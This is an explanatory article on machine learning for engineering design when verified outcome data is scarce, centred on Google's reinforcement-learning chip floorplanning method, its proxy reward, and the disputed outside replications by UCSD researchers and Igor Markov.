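# Machine learning for engineering design with little verified outcome data

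## Why engineering design has so little outcome data

Engineering design turns a statement of what a product must do into a description exact enough for a factory to make it. For a computer chip, the description is a layout of transistors, often billions of them, and the wires that join them. For a circuit board, it is a map of parts and copper tracks, and for a bracket or a gear, it is a shape and a material. Machine learning programs improve by fitting examples or scores instead of following rules that a person wrote. Researchers in all of these fields now use them to predict how a design will perform, search for better designs and generate parts of a design.

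Machine learning models for design learn most readily from real outcomes, such as whether a design worked or ran too hot. Few of these outcomes are available in engineering because most designs are never built, and companies seldom publish how the built ones performed. The models are therefore trained on substitutes for real outcomes, and how well they work depends largely on how closely the substitutes match the real results.

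A design task begins with a specification, such as a processor that must run at two billion steps a second on less than five watts. Usually, too many candidates might meet it to list them all. Suppose an engineer has to arrange 100 memory blocks on a chip divided into a grid of 1,000 squares, with at most one block centred on each square. The number of possible arrangements has 298 digits, without counting the ways to place the rest of the circuit. Many of these arrangements are useless because blocks overlap, but the rest are still far too many for any computer to check. A team might look at some thousands of candidates, work up a handful in detail, and build one.

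### From specification to finished chip

Designers of a digital chip first describe the chip's behaviour in code, using a hardware description language such as Verilog. Software then translates the code into a netlist, a list of the circuit's components and the connections between them. Some components are macros, which are large pre-designed blocks such as memories. Most are standard cells, the small logic gates that fill the space around the macros.

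A netlist has no geometry, so an engineer or a program first decides where the macros go, a step called floorplanning or macro placement. Place-and-route software then positions all the cells and draws all the wires. *See it to Place it* (2026), a paper on macro placement, lists the steps in this process: detailed placement, buffering (adding small amplifiers along the wires), building the network that carries the clock signal, routing, and a last round of timing repairs. Software can give good estimates of the chip's power, performance (meaning speed) and area, known together as PPA, only after these steps.

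When the estimates are good enough and the layout has passed its checks, the company sends the design to be manufactured, a step called tape-out. The first chips come back some months later, and engineers begin to measure them. These measurements combine the effect of the floorplan with the effects of everything the later software did.

### Money, secrecy and the designs nobody built

The most obvious obstacle is the cost of finding out whether a design works. According to Reuters' *OpenAI set to finalise first custom chip design this year*, a news report from February 2025, a typical tape-out costs tens of millions of dollars and takes about six months to produce a finished chip. If the chip doesn't work, the company has to find the fault and tape out again.

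Estimates for a whole design programme are higher and vary more. Reuters' industry sources put the cost of a single version of an ambitious chip at $500 million. Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design* reports an estimate from the consultancy International Business Strategies that includes about $314 million for software and about $154 million for verification (testing the design before manufacture). SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, argued in 2022 that the costs published by other consultancies were far too high. *The role of neuromorphic principles in the future of biomedicine and healthcare* (2026), the record of a workshop on brain-inspired chips, gives participants' much lower estimates of $2 million to $30 million for a new chip design. It also quotes minimum orders of $5,000 or $6,250 for a share of a "multi-project wafer", a factory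 run shared by several customers. A university group can therefore afford to measure a small test chip, but nobody can afford to measure thousands of candidate designs.

Design also takes a long time, and its length is hard to measure from outside the company. Tom's Hardware gives one and a half to two years as typical for a custom chip designed from scratch. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that its first chip, Jalapeño, had gone from initial design to tape-out in nine months, which it believes is the fastest such cycle for an advanced chip. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) of SemiAnalysis count about 16 months for the same chip, because they start from when the company began hiring the team.

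Most chip designs fail on the first attempt. The industry's usual measure is first-silicon success, the share of projects whose first manufactured version can go into production without another round, or "respin". Siemens EDA, a maker of chip-design software, surveys this with the Wilson Research Group. Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026) reports that 5% of respondents working on custom chips had first-silicon success, down from 14.4% in 2024. In Semiconductor Engineering's *First-Time Silicon Success Plummets*, Harry Foster, who leads the survey, said the figure had historically been around 30% and was 24% in the survey before 2024's.

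The fall is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The study's *Executive Findings* put the number of custom-chip participants at 320, so 5% is about 16 people. Designers of processors and AI accelerators, which are among the hardest chips to get right, made up an unusually large part of the sample. Siemens EDA also changed how it recruited respondents in 2024, which weakens comparison with earlier years, and it sells verification tools, which a low success rate gives customers a reason to buy. Foster declines to name a cause. The more important limitation for machine learning is that a survey yields a percentage, not the 300 or so failed designs with a note of what went wrong in each.

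Chip designs stay inside companies. *Academia x Industry* (Lee, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a joint paper by chip designers at Meta and university researchers, contrasts this with software, where public repositories hold billions of lines of code along with bug reports and tests. Chip data is covered by non-disclosure agreements, stored in formats that differ between tool vendors, and tied to particular manufacturing processes. The tool logs, timing reports and bug reports that would explain why engineers changed a design are just as private. *Revolution or Hype?* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adds that vendors of design software see many customers' chips but must keep each customer's data separate, so no single collection of data is large enough.

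Public data is scarce by comparison. *GenAI for Systems* (2026) puts the volume of public Verilog code at under 0.5% of that of Python or JavaScript, and Verilog code describes a chip's design but not how the chip turned out. For analog circuits, which handle continuously varying signals such as sound or radio waves, *LOADBench* (2026) attributes the shortage to the agreements that cover manufacturers' process development kits, the files that describe a factory's transistors. Many researchers use synthetic data instead, though its resemblance to real circuits is uncertain. For digital chips, *ArtNet* (2025) uses a program to generate artificial netlists that supplement the few real ones.

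More openness would help with all of this, but it would not provide outcome data for designs that nobody built. Suppose a team scores 1,000 floorplans with a quick formula, runs place and route on the best ten and manufactures one. If the formula wrongly rejected a floorplan that would have made a better chip, there is no record of the mistake. The team's only outcome comes from a design that passed every earlier test, so it is of little use for estimating how often those tests reject good designs. A programmer choosing between two versions of a program could run both and compare them. It is also hard to identify the cause of a single outcome, since a chip may run too slowly because of its floorplan, its routing, or a specification that asked for too much.

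### A ladder of evidence

Engineers evaluate a design before the product is finished, using cheaper evidence first. The kinds of evidence range roughly from fast and crude to slow and dependable.

| Evidence | Example | Time for one answer | What it can miss | Answers in a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quick formula | Estimated wire length of a floorplan | A second or less | Whatever later design stages change | 604,800 at one second each |
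| Simulator | Place and route, then timing and power analysis | Hours | Errors in its physical models; conditions nobody thought to simulate | 16 at ten hours each |
| Formal or rule check | Proof that two circuits behave alike | Seconds to days | Anything outside the property it tests | Thousands, or a handful |
| Bench measurement | A manufactured chip in the laboratory | Months | Ageing, rare conditions, real workloads | None |
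| Use in the field | Chips in customers' machines | Years | Which design decision caused a fault | None |

A common quick formula for floorplans is half-perimeter wirelength. For each group of pins that must be joined, the program finds the smallest rectangle that contains them all and adds its width to its height. Pins at positions (0,0), (3,1) and (2,5) need a rectangle 3 wide and 5 high, so they contribute 8. The sum over all groups is a reasonable estimate of total wire length, but it doesn't account for the limited space that wires must share. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* (2026) reports a classical search program that arranged macros in as little as 0.03 seconds but left tens of thousands of violations of the manufacturer's rules.

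"Simulator" here means any software that calculates physical behaviour from a detailed model. For a chip, this involves completing the layout and then calculating how long each signal takes to arrive. For a machine part, it is usually finite element analysis (FEA), which splits the part into small pieces to compute stress, deflection or heat. *PlaceReasoner-Beta* notes that one pass of place and route with timing repair can take hours. Repeated passes on a large design take weeks, according to Chen, Ganesh and colleagues (2026) in *Report for NSF Workshop on AI for Electronic Design Automation*. Researchers therefore limit how many they run. *See it to Place it* took its floorplans through the complete flow on four designs, and some of its published averages cover two attempts because the routing software could not finish the third.

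Formal checks and rule checks are hard to place on the ladder because their results are exact but cover only a narrow question. In an equivalence check, software proves mathematically that two circuits give the same output for every input. A design rule check tests whether a layout obeys the manufacturer's thousands of geometric rules. A chip that is slow and uses too much power can pass both. Siemens EDA's *Five Signals from the 2026 Functional Verification Study* describes products that fail even though every block was correct and every formal property held, because the problems arose between parts that different teams had verified separately.

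Engineers find many chip design problems by testing manufactured chips in the lab. An article by SemiAnalysis (2022) traces the development of two Intel server processors. Intel had its first Ice Lake chips in late 2018 and launched the processor in April 2021 after many respins, or revised versions of the chip. Sapphire Rapids first powered on in June 2020, and Intel was still revising it two years later. Each respin needs at least some new masks, the stencils used to print a chip's layers, and these are among the largest costs of sending a design to be manufactured. Engineers therefore get their most informative evidence only a few times per product, each time about a slightly different chip.

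Field use exposes a product to conditions that a laboratory cannot reproduce. Participants in the neuromorphic workshop gave the example of chips inside the body, where temperature swings, the body's reaction to a foreign object and the decay of materials make long-term reliability hard to predict. Data from field use comes too late to fix the product in question, since a company cannot patch a chip's wiring as it patches software.

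The longer each evaluation of a design takes, the fewer results a week can produce. A computer that applies a one-second formula without pause gets 604,800 answers in a week. The same computer completes only 16 place-and-route runs if each takes ten hours. An engineer who starts an eight-hour run each evening and reads the result in the morning, as Lee and colleagues describe, gets seven. A factory that needs six months to return a result gives none that week. Adding computers raises the first two numbers but doesn't change their ratio. Vendors also charge for design software by the seat, so it costs more to add slow runs than to add formula evaluations.

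### Learning from stand-ins

These numbers largely determine which kinds of machine learning are practical. Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a system by trial and error to choose actions that raise a numerical reward. In floorplanning, each action places one macro. The program computes the reward after placing all the macros, and training makes the choices that led to high rewards more likely in later trials. RL needs trials rather than a library of good designs, which is its main appeal in a field that has no such library to share.

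*An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (Cheng, Kahng and colleagues, 2026) gives settings for the public version of Google's 2021 floorplanning method that produce 256 complete floorplans in each of 200 training rounds, or 51,200 in total. Scoring them takes about 14 hours at one second each, but would take one computer 58 years at ten hours each. The reward therefore has to be a proxy cost, a quickly computed formula that stands in for PPA, with lower values better. Cheng and colleagues use "true reward" only for the figures that a commercial place-and-route tool gives afterwards, and even these are a simulator's estimates.

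Reward misspecification is a gap between the score a system is trained on and the result its makers want. Total wire length is again a simple example. A chip's clock can run no faster than its slowest signal path allows, so a floorplan that shortens thousands of unimportant wires but lengthens one on that path can reduce total wire length and still make the chip slower.

Searching more candidates can widen the gap between a design's score and its real quality. Suppose each score is the candidate's real quality plus a random error, and that quality and error are independent and follow bell curves of equal width. If 604,800 candidates are scored, then on average half of the top scorer's lead over the mean will come from quality and half from error. Real scoring formulas do worse when their errors follow a pattern, because a system that learns from the score can also learn the pattern.

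One way to narrow the gap is a surrogate model, a learned model that quickly predicts a slow simulator's output. Engineers run the simulator on a sample of designs, fit the model to the results, then use it in place of the simulator. Chen and colleagues report that such models already do this for timing, power and routability analysis. But at 16 runs a week, one computer needs more than a year to produce 1,000 training examples. The surrogate also inherits the simulator's errors. Learned models often fail on designs or manufacturing processes unlike those in their training data, which Chen and colleagues list among the field's main obstacles.

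Another source is expert examples. A program studies layouts that experienced engineers made and learns to produce similar ones. A good layout partly reflects past failures, since its maker has seen chips come back from the factory, and for outsiders this may be the nearest thing to outcome data. But the layout doesn't show why the engineer made each choice. Lee and colleagues point out that the reasons for many decisions, such as why a particular timing warning is harmless, exist only in engineers' heads and leave the company with them. A program that imitates experts also can't tell where they were wrong.

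Lee and colleagues see more promise in using formal and rule checks as the reward. These checks give the same result every time, need no library of past designs, and in the simplest cases run fast enough to guide a system at every step. But they cover only what someone has written down as a rule. In most companies, whether a timing margin is comfortable or a rule violation tolerable is a matter of judgement, and Chen and colleagues observe that many design rules are negotiable between manufacturer and customer.

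## Google's 2021 chip-floorplanning method and its reward

The best-known floorplanning system trained on a proxy cost comes from Google. In *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (*Nature*, 2021), Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues described a reinforcement learning system that places the macros of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), the company's own chips for running AI models. They reported that in less than six hours the system produces floorplans as good as or better than those of human engineers on every key metric. Google released a version of the code as Circuit Training in 2022 and named the method AlphaChip in 2024.

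A chip like a TPU consists of dozens of blocks, such as a memory controller or a group of arithmetic units, and Google's system lays out one block at a time. Human engineers took months to do the same job. They arranged the macros by hand, waited up to 72 hours for commercial software to evaluate the result, and tried again.

### How the system places macros

A typical block has up to a few hundred macros and millions of standard cells. Positioning every cell in every trial would take far too long, so a program called hMETIS first groups the cells into a few thousand clusters with few wires running between them. The system divides the canvas (the area available to the block) into a grid, with about 30 rows and 30 columns on average. Google's public test case is Ariane, a small open-source processor with 133 macros. TILOS's *Our Progress*, the log of a research project that rebuilt parts of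 Google's code, gives Ariane's grid as 35 columns by 33 rows.

The system then represents the netlist as a graph that a neural network can use. The graph's points are the macros and clusters, and its lines are the connections between them. In the paper, the strength of a connection depends on how many registers (small memory cells that hold a signal between clock ticks) lie between two components. The strength is 1 for no registers, halves with each one, and drops to zero beyond four. Cheng and colleagues found that the released code instead counts only direct connections.

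A graph neural network first gives each component in this graph a list of 32 numbers computed from its type, size and position. For each connection, the network then combines the lists of the two components it joins, and it replaces each component's list with the average of the results for its connections. After several rounds of these two updates, a component's list reflects its wider neighbourhood in the circuit, so components on the same signal path tend to have similar lists.

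The system places the largest macro first, because a large macro might not fit if it came last. For each macro, a second network, the policy, assigns a probability to every square of the grid. The system rules out any square where the macro would overlap another or push the density above 0.6, draws one of the remaining squares at random according to the probabilities, and centres the macro there. It repeats this until all the macros are in place.

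A force-directed method then places the clusters of standard cells. It treats the wires as springs that pull connected components together, adds a force that pushes overlapping components apart, and moves everything a little at a time. The system uses these cluster positions only to compute the score. To evaluate a floorplan properly, engineers keep the macros where they are and use commercial software to place all the individual cells from scratch.

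The policy receives its reward only after placing the last macro, so on Ariane, which has 133 macros, it gets 132 rewards of zero and then one score. A third network estimates the expected score of a partial layout, which helps the training algorithm distinguish good moves from lucky ones.

### The reward

The reward for a finished floorplan is a weighted sum with a minus sign, so that a lower cost gives a higher reward:

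reward = −wirelength − λ × congestion − γ × density

The weights λ and γ set how much congestion and density matter relative to wirelength. Wirelength is the half-perimeter estimate with small changes. The paper's formula adds one to each side of a net's rectangle, so a net that spans 3 by 5 counts as 10 instead of 8, and a correction increases the estimate for nets with many pins. The program then scales the total. To measure congestion, it draws a simple route for each net, adds up the share of wiring capacity the routes use in each grid square, and averages the most crowded tenth of the squares. Density measures how full the squares are.

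The formula omits timing, power and area because Mirhoseini and colleagues wanted to compute each score in a few milliseconds. They included wirelength because it is quick to compute and tends to rise and fall with power and delay. Goldie (2025), one of the two lead authors, adds in the doctoral thesis *Reinforcement Learning for Sequential Decision-Making* that summing several rough measures partly cancels their errors and gives the policy less chance to exploit the faults of any single one. How closely this sum tracks the quality of the finished chip became one of the main points of dispute.

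The weights are also in doubt. The paper sets both λ and γ to 0.01. *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023), an earlier study by Cheng and colleagues, reports that the released code uses 0.5 for congestion and 1.0 for density. According to slides from UCSD, where the group works, a Google engineer recommended 0.5 for both in August 2022.

The Ariane example shows how much the choice matters. Google published the scores of its own best run, with a wirelength of 0.098, a density of 0.511 and a congestion of 0.868. With both weights at 0.5, the cost is

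0.098 + 0.5 × 0.511 + 0.5 × 0.868 = 0.787

Wirelength makes up about an eighth of this total. The table shows the same floorplan's score under each set of weights, assuming that the three terms are on the same scale in the paper and the code.

| Source of the weights | Congestion weight | Density weight | Total cost | Wirelength's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 paper | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.112 | 88% |
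| Released code | 0.5 | 1.0 | 1.043 | 9% |
| Google engineer's advice | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.787 | 12% |

Making the wires 10% longer to reduce congestion adds 0.0098 to the cost. With a congestion weight of 0.5, the change lowers the total cost if congestion falls by more than about 2%. With the paper's weight it never does, because removing all the congestion would lower the cost by only 0.0087. A system trained with the paper's weights therefore does almost nothing but minimise wirelength within a density limit, while one trained with the code's weights mostly spreads components out.

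Mirhoseini and colleagues tested the effect of the congestion weight on one of their TPU blocks, using commercial software to judge the results. A weight of 0.1, ten times the value they report for their main experiments, was the best compromise and also gave better timing. In *That Chip Has Sailed* (2024), a reply to critics, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, who also co-wrote the original paper, say that the congestion and density terms may need adjusting for older manufacturing processes, where wires become crowded at different densities. If so, the right weights depend on the manufacturing process as well as the design, and finding them requires running the slow commercial tools.

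### Practice on earlier blocks

The system differs from earlier floorplanning software mainly in that it can apply what it learned on one block to the next. It does this in three stages.

The researchers first trained the graph network on an easier task, predicting the score of a given floorplan. They collected 10,000 floorplans, 2,000 for each of five TPU blocks, by saving the output of simple policies at different points in training. Early floorplans were poor and later ones better, so the collection covered a wide range of quality. They then discarded the part of the network that made the final prediction and used the rest as the front end of the floorplanning policy.

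In the second stage, pre-training, the researchers trained the policy to place macros on 20 TPU blocks for 48 hours. The blocks varied in function and number of macros, and some were mostly macros while others were mostly standard cells. Finally, in fine-tuning, they trained the policy on the new block for up to six hours, stopping early if the score had not improved by at least 0.5% in two hours. They could also skip fine-tuning and use the pre-trained policy to place the new block directly, which took less than a second.

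Pre-training improved the scores. On Ariane, a pre-trained policy converged more than 30 hours sooner than one trained from scratch. On all the blocks tested, 12 hours of fine-tuning gave better scores than 24 hours of training from scratch. The researchers pre-trained policies on sets of two, five and 20 blocks, and the larger sets gave better floorplans on a block the policy had not seen. With only two blocks, the policy soon began to memorise them, and its results on the new block got worse as training went on.

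Training and all of these comparisons use the proxy cost. No stage uses timing reports or measurements from finished chips, so the policy learns which placements score well on the formula.

### What the paper reported

For the main test, Mirhoseini and colleagues fine-tuned the pre-trained policy on five TPU blocks that were not used in pre-training. They kept the details of the blocks confidential. They compared the results with the layouts that Google's engineers had made for the previous TPU and with those produced by RePlAce, a leading academic program that treats components as electric charges that repel each other. Two of the researchers behind RePlAce, Chung-Kuan Cheng and Andrew Kahng, later led the best-known outside tests of Google's method.

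The researchers fixed each method's macros in place, and commercial software then positioned the standard cells and estimated the results. The software made these estimates before the clock network and detailed wiring were designed, work that Google handed to another company. The estimates are more reliable than the proxy cost, but they describe an unfinished layout.

Two of the metrics measure timing. Negative slack is the amount by which a signal arrives too late for the clock. Worst negative slack is this amount for the latest path, and total negative slack is the sum over all late paths. The table shows on how many of the five blocks Google's method did better than, the same as, or worse than each baseline.

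| Metric | Against engineers (better / same / worse) | Against RePlAce (better / same / worse) |
|---|---|---|
| Worst negative slack | 5 / 0 / 0 | 5 / 0 / 0 |
| Total negative slack | 2 / 0 / 3 | 4 / 0 / 1 |
| Area | 4 / 0 / 1 | 4 / 0 / 1 |
| Power | 3 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 1 / 2 |
| Wirelength | 3 / 0 / 2 | 2 / 0 / 3 |
| Horizontal congestion | 1 / 0 / 4 | 4 / 1 / 0 |
| Vertical congestion | 2 / 1 / 2 | 4 / 1 / 0 |

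The method beat the engineers in 20 of the 35 comparisons, tied one and lost 14. Many of the losses are harmless. Horizontal congestion was higher on four blocks, but it never exceeded 0.45%, and the paper treats anything up to 1% as acceptable. Most differences in area and wirelength are small. Its largest gains came on a single block, where it reduced area by 16%, power by 12% and wirelength by 6%.

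Total negative slack on that same block was 170 nanoseconds, against 98 for the engineers' layout, and on another block it was 141 against 97. The method reliably shortened the worst path but left more total lateness for later steps to repair. "Superior or comparable" is a fair description of most of the table, but not of the total negative slack results.

The comparison with RePlAce shows that wirelength alone can be a poor measure of a layout's quality. RePlAce produced shorter wires on three of the five blocks, by 13% in one case, but the researchers judged its layouts for three blocks unusable because the timing was too slow or the wiring too crowded. They ran RePlAce without its option for optimising timing, which may have made its results worse. However, they gave it the same clusters as their own method and a density setting that improved its results, and Goldie and colleagues say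 they consulted Kahng about the settings before publication.

The researchers also compared the method with simulated annealing, a classical search that makes random changes to a layout and accepts fewer harmful ones over time. They ran 80 annealing searches of 18 hours each with different settings and kept the best. The annealed layouts had on average 14.4% more wirelength and 24.1% more congestion than the method's. This comparison used only the proxy measures, and later researchers got a different result with stronger versions of annealing.

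The six hours in the headline claim cover fine-tuning on 16 machines, each with one GPU and ten CPUs. They don't include the 48 hours of pre-training, the commercial software's work afterwards, or the steps that Google outsourced. The engineers' months include much time spent waiting for the software as well as time spent moving macros. The saving is still very large, but the six hours and the months measure different things.

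The researchers counted one graphics processor as ten ordinary ones, which put their method at 1,920 processor-hours per block and annealing at 2,880. Pre-training took another 19,200. A company would therefore have to lay out more than 20 blocks before the method, including pre-training, used less computing than annealing. That is no obstacle for Google, which designs dozens of blocks for each TPU, but it might be for a smaller firm.

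The table also gives only one result per block, so it does not show how much the results would vary between runs. The researchers repeated fine-tuning eight times on Ariane with different random starting points, and the total proxy cost varied very little (a standard deviation of 0.0022). They did not report how much timing or power varied.

### The 2024 addendum

*Nature* published an addendum to the paper in September 2024. On the same day, Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the method's new name, AlphaChip, and the release of a pre-trained checkpoint, a saved copy of the trained policy. The Decoder's *Google DeepMind opens up AlphaChip* reported that the policy had been pre-trained on 20 TPU blocks, and that the researchers advised users to pre-train on their own blocks as well. The release let outsiders start from Google's pre-trained policy instead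 of training from scratch, but it did not let them examine the 20 blocks.

The most important technical clarification concerned the standard cells' starting positions. The software that produces the netlist also gives each cell a rough position, which the system uses when it forms clusters. Cheng and colleagues cite the addendum for its discussion of these positions. The 2021 paper had said that this software takes account of the floorplan's size and the positions of its outer pins, but had not mentioned any use of the cells' positions.

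This matters because a rough layout from a good commercial tool already contains information about which cells belong near each other. If the method needed this information, part of the credit for its results would belong to the tool. The method would also depend on an input that the paper's readers did not know about and that someone repeating the work might leave out.

Goldie and colleagues say that the positions had a minor role. hMETIS can produce clusters of very uneven size, and the system used the positions to even them out. The policy never receives them. Goldie and colleagues also ran the method on one block of a later TPU without the positions, setting hMETIS to make balanced clusters from the start. Without the positions, wirelength was 0.8% lower and total negative slack about 5% worse, which suggests that they made little difference. However, the test covered only one block,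 which nobody outside Google can examine, and the two studies by Cheng and colleagues report different sizes for the effect. Google has since dropped the step from its production process.

### Why past chips should help

Google's 2021 paper estimates that 1,000 clusters can be placed on 1,000 squares in more than 10^2,500 ways, compared with about 10^360 positions in the game of Go. A search can try only a tiny fraction of these layouts, so its result depends on which ones it tries. Simulated annealing and RePlAce both start each block from scratch, using nothing learned in earlier runs.

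Chip blocks have a lot in common. Each generation of TPU needs memory controllers, network blocks and data buffers, and Google DeepMind says its system practises on those of earlier generations before it places the current ones. An engineer would likewise draw on experience with earlier memory controllers when laying out a new one. At a workshop in 2021, Young-Joon Lee, one of the paper's authors, said he expected a learning system to do better because it can learn how the features of a design relate to the goal (Edwards, 2021, *AI's design speedups, with and without machine learning*).

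In one example from the paper, the pre-trained policy arranged Ariane's macros around a space in the middle of the canvas on its first attempt, leaving room for the standard cells and shortening the wires. A policy trained from scratch took many hours to find the same arrangement. Goldie and colleagues compare testing the method without pre-training to testing AlphaGo, the program that mastered Go, before it has trained on any games.

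If the argument is right, the method would have two further advantages. A trained policy can place a block in less than a second, so chip architects could lay out and compare many versions of a processor instead of waiting months for a single answer. RL needs only a score, so it can work with measures such as congestion that have no smooth mathematical form. Programs like RePlAce need smooth approximations of these measures because they use the gradient of their objective function.

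Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind study of 20 TPU blocks, run by Google in May 2020, whose results don't depend on the proxy cost. The engineer responsible for each block ranked unlabelled layouts by their final metrics, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. Google's method beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on four, with three ties. It beat another on 15 and lost on one, with four ties. Google has not named the programs or published the underlying figures because the licences for such software forbid public comparisons. The study supports the claim that the method worked well at Google in 2020, but it can't show how much of that success came from practice.

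The 2021 paper's evidence on pre-training covers only speed and proxy cost. Cheng and colleagues point out that it never compares timing, power or area with and without pre-training. They also quote the instructions Google released with the code in January 2022, which say that training from scratch on Ariane gave results comparable to or better than the paper's pre-trained ones. Goldie and colleagues say the instructions are meant for checking that the software installs and runs on one simple case, and do not reproduce the full method.

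## The replication tests of Google's method and the replies

Since 2021, researchers have published four assessments of Google's floorplanning method, all concluding that older methods match or beat it. One is from a group inside Google, two are from a team at the University of California, San Diego (UCSD), and one is from Igor Markov, a chip-layout researcher who compared the others' data. In November 2024, Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean replied, arguing mainly that nobody had run their method properly. The UCSD team then repeated its experiments with those objections in mind, and the resulting study, published in 2026, is the strongest evidence available to outsiders.

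Nobody outside Google can repeat the 2021 experiments exactly, because the TPU test blocks are confidential. Google published its code seven months after the paper. Two parts of that code, the program that computes the proxy cost and the one that places the clusters of standard cells, came only as compiled files that users can run but not read. Outside tests therefore use other circuits, and their results depend partly on how well the testers reconstructed Google's procedure.

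### A dissenting study inside Google

The manuscript "Stronger Baselines" became public on 28 March 2022, according to slides from UCSD. Most of its authors worked at Google and could use the company's internal code and TPU blocks. They were concerned that the 2021 paper had compared its method with a weak version of simulated annealing, which could only swap two macros, shift one or mirror it. The group added move and shuffle operations and started the search from better layouts, with the macros in a spiral around the edge of the canvas or packed in order from one corner.

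Markov's journal article *Reevaluating Google's Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement* (2024) describes the results. The group tested Google's method and annealing on 20 TPU blocks and 17 public IBM circuits from a 2004 benchmark, giving both the same computing resources. Annealing usually reached a lower proxy cost in less time, and pre-training had little effect on the comparison. On the IBM circuits, Google's method also did worse than RePlAce, and on one circuit its wires were 60% longer. Markov attributes the longer wires to the method's grid, which only allows a macro to be placed at the centre of a square and so spreads small macros apart.

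Goldie and colleagues dismiss the manuscript. A Google committee reviewed it in 2022 and decided that the experiments did not support its conclusions. Goldie and colleagues say they gave the committee one-line scripts that produced much better results for their method than the manuscript reported, and that these results also beat the stronger annealing. Google has published neither those results nor the TPU blocks, so outsiders cannot settle this part of the argument, though they can run the IBM circuits, as the San Diego team did.

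### The first San Diego study

The team's first paper, *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, appeared in 2023. It covers three open-source designs: Ariane, with 133 macros, BlackParrot, with 220, and MemPool, with 324. The team prepared each design for a public 45nm technology and a commercial 12nm one, which made six test cases. (The number of nanometres names a generation of manufacturing technology, and smaller numbers are newer.)

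Ariane, Google's public test case, is an easy one. The team measured this by randomly swapping macros of the same size in finished floorplans from Google's method, then rerunning the place-and-route software. The swaps lengthened the wires by 16% on Ariane and 34% on BlackParrot, and on MemPool the software failed every time.

For each test case the team placed the macros with Google's released code, annealing, RePlAce, Nvidia's AutoDMP and Cadence's commercial Concurrent Macro Placer. Engineers at IBM, ETH Zurich and UCSD also placed them by hand. Cadence's software then completed the layout, including the clock network and detailed wiring, whereas Google's 2021 figures came from an earlier stage.

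Annealing had the lowest proxy cost in four of the six cases, and Google's method had the lowest in the two MemPool cases. Annealing gave shorter wires than Google's method in five cases but more total negative slack in four. On BlackParrot and MemPool, the engineers' layouts had better final figures than those from Google's method.

The results were more lopsided on the IBM circuits. Annealing had a lower proxy cost than Google's method on all 17, and RePlAce, which needs no training, had a lower one than annealing on all 17. Annealing still beat Google's method when the team tried other weights in the reward formula on two of the circuits. However, the team's runs of Google's method produced longer wires on 15 of the 17 circuits than the group inside Google had reported, so something in the team's set-up may have held the method back.

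The team also examined the starting positions of the standard cells, which Google's clustering step uses. When the team put every component at a single point instead of its real position, Google's method produced wires 7 to 10% longer on Ariane, so the team concluded that the positions mattered. Goldie and colleagues call this test contrived, because stacking every component in one spot makes the clustering step produce useless clusters. The 2026 study supports Goldie and colleagues on the size of the effect. On a 7nm version of Ariane, the run with real starting positions had the longest wires of the five runs, and a run with no starting positions had wires 5% shorter.

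The two sides also disagree about Google's part in the 2023 study. The San Diego paper reports that Google engineers ran the method on the team's version of Ariane and got a matching training curve. Goldie and colleagues say that the engineers confirmed only that training from scratch works on one simple example. They also say that the engineers had warned the team that it was using too little computing power and should adjust the reward's weights.

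### Markov's review

Markov (2023) set out the case against the 2021 paper in a preprint, *The False Dawn*, followed by a journal article in November 2024. Neither contains new experiments. Markov argues that two groups, one with Google's internal code and one with the public release, wrote separate annealing programs and reached the same conclusion.

The article also suggests why the method might do worse than the alternatives. The method places macros one at a time and never revises them, whereas annealing can change any earlier choice. It also works on clusters of cells, and a grouping that cuts few wires does not always lead to a good layout. The 2021 paper gave RePlAce the same clusters, although RePlAce was designed to move millions of individual cells. Markov also cites a 2022 follow-up by Google engineers, in which pre-training on varied TPU blocks sped up training but did not improve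 the floorplans.

Markov's review adds less independent evidence than it seems to, because two groups did the experiments and he belonged to one of them. Goldie and colleagues point out that he co-wrote "Stronger Baselines" without saying so in the review, and that he worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. Some of his charges also go beyond the data. He calls it likely that Google's test blocks resembled its training blocks too closely, mainly because Google has kept both sets secret. That secrecy makes the charge impossible to rule out, but it is not evidence for it.

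### The objections and the second San Diego study

In their reply, *That Chip Has Sailed*, Goldie and colleagues focus on the 2023 San Diego study, which they regard as the only substantive evidence in Markov's review. Their main complaints are that the San Diego team did no pre-training, used too little computing power, stopped training too early, chose outdated technologies and published without peer review. Cheng and colleagues designed the 2026 study around these complaints.

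| Setting | Google, 2021 | San Diego, 2023 | San Diego, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 20 TPU blocks, 48 hours | None | Google's released checkpoint; the team's own pre-training on Ariane |
| GPUs | 16 | 8 | 8 |
| Data-collection jobs | 512 | 26 | 256 |
| Length of training on the test block | Up to 6 hours | 200 iterations | Up to 400 iterations, mostly 35 to 113 hours |
| Technology | 7nm or newer | 45nm and 12nm | 45nm, 12nm and 7nm |

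The most serious complaint is the lack of pre-training, since the method's main selling point is that it learns from earlier blocks. The San Diego team trained from scratch in 2023 because Google had released no pre-trained policy, and in June 2023 Google still stated in its documentation that it could not share one. Goldie and colleagues answer that users could have pre-trained on their own blocks. For the 2026 study, the team fine-tuned the checkpoint that Google released in August 2024 and also pre-trained policies on altered copies of its test circuits. However, Google trained its checkpoint on TPU blocks, so Ariane and MemPool probably differ more from the training data than the next TPU would. Altered copies of a single processor are also a poor substitute for a company's archive of past designs.

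Both sides cite the same 2022 follow-up by Google engineers in their argument over computing power. Goldie and colleagues point to its finding that more GPUs gave better floorplans, with the best score only at eight, the most tested. Cheng and colleagues point to its explanation that eight GPUs let the program learn from 1,024 examples at each step, which makes training steadier. The San Diego team also uses 1,024 examples per step, as Google did in 2021. According to the follow-up, extra data-collection jobs (programs that generate and score floorplans for the policy to learn from) speed up training but don't improve the results. If so, the San Diego team's remaining shortfall in computing power makes training slower without making the floorplans worse. This is an inference from Google's documents, because nobody outside Google has published a run with 16 GPUs and 512 jobs.

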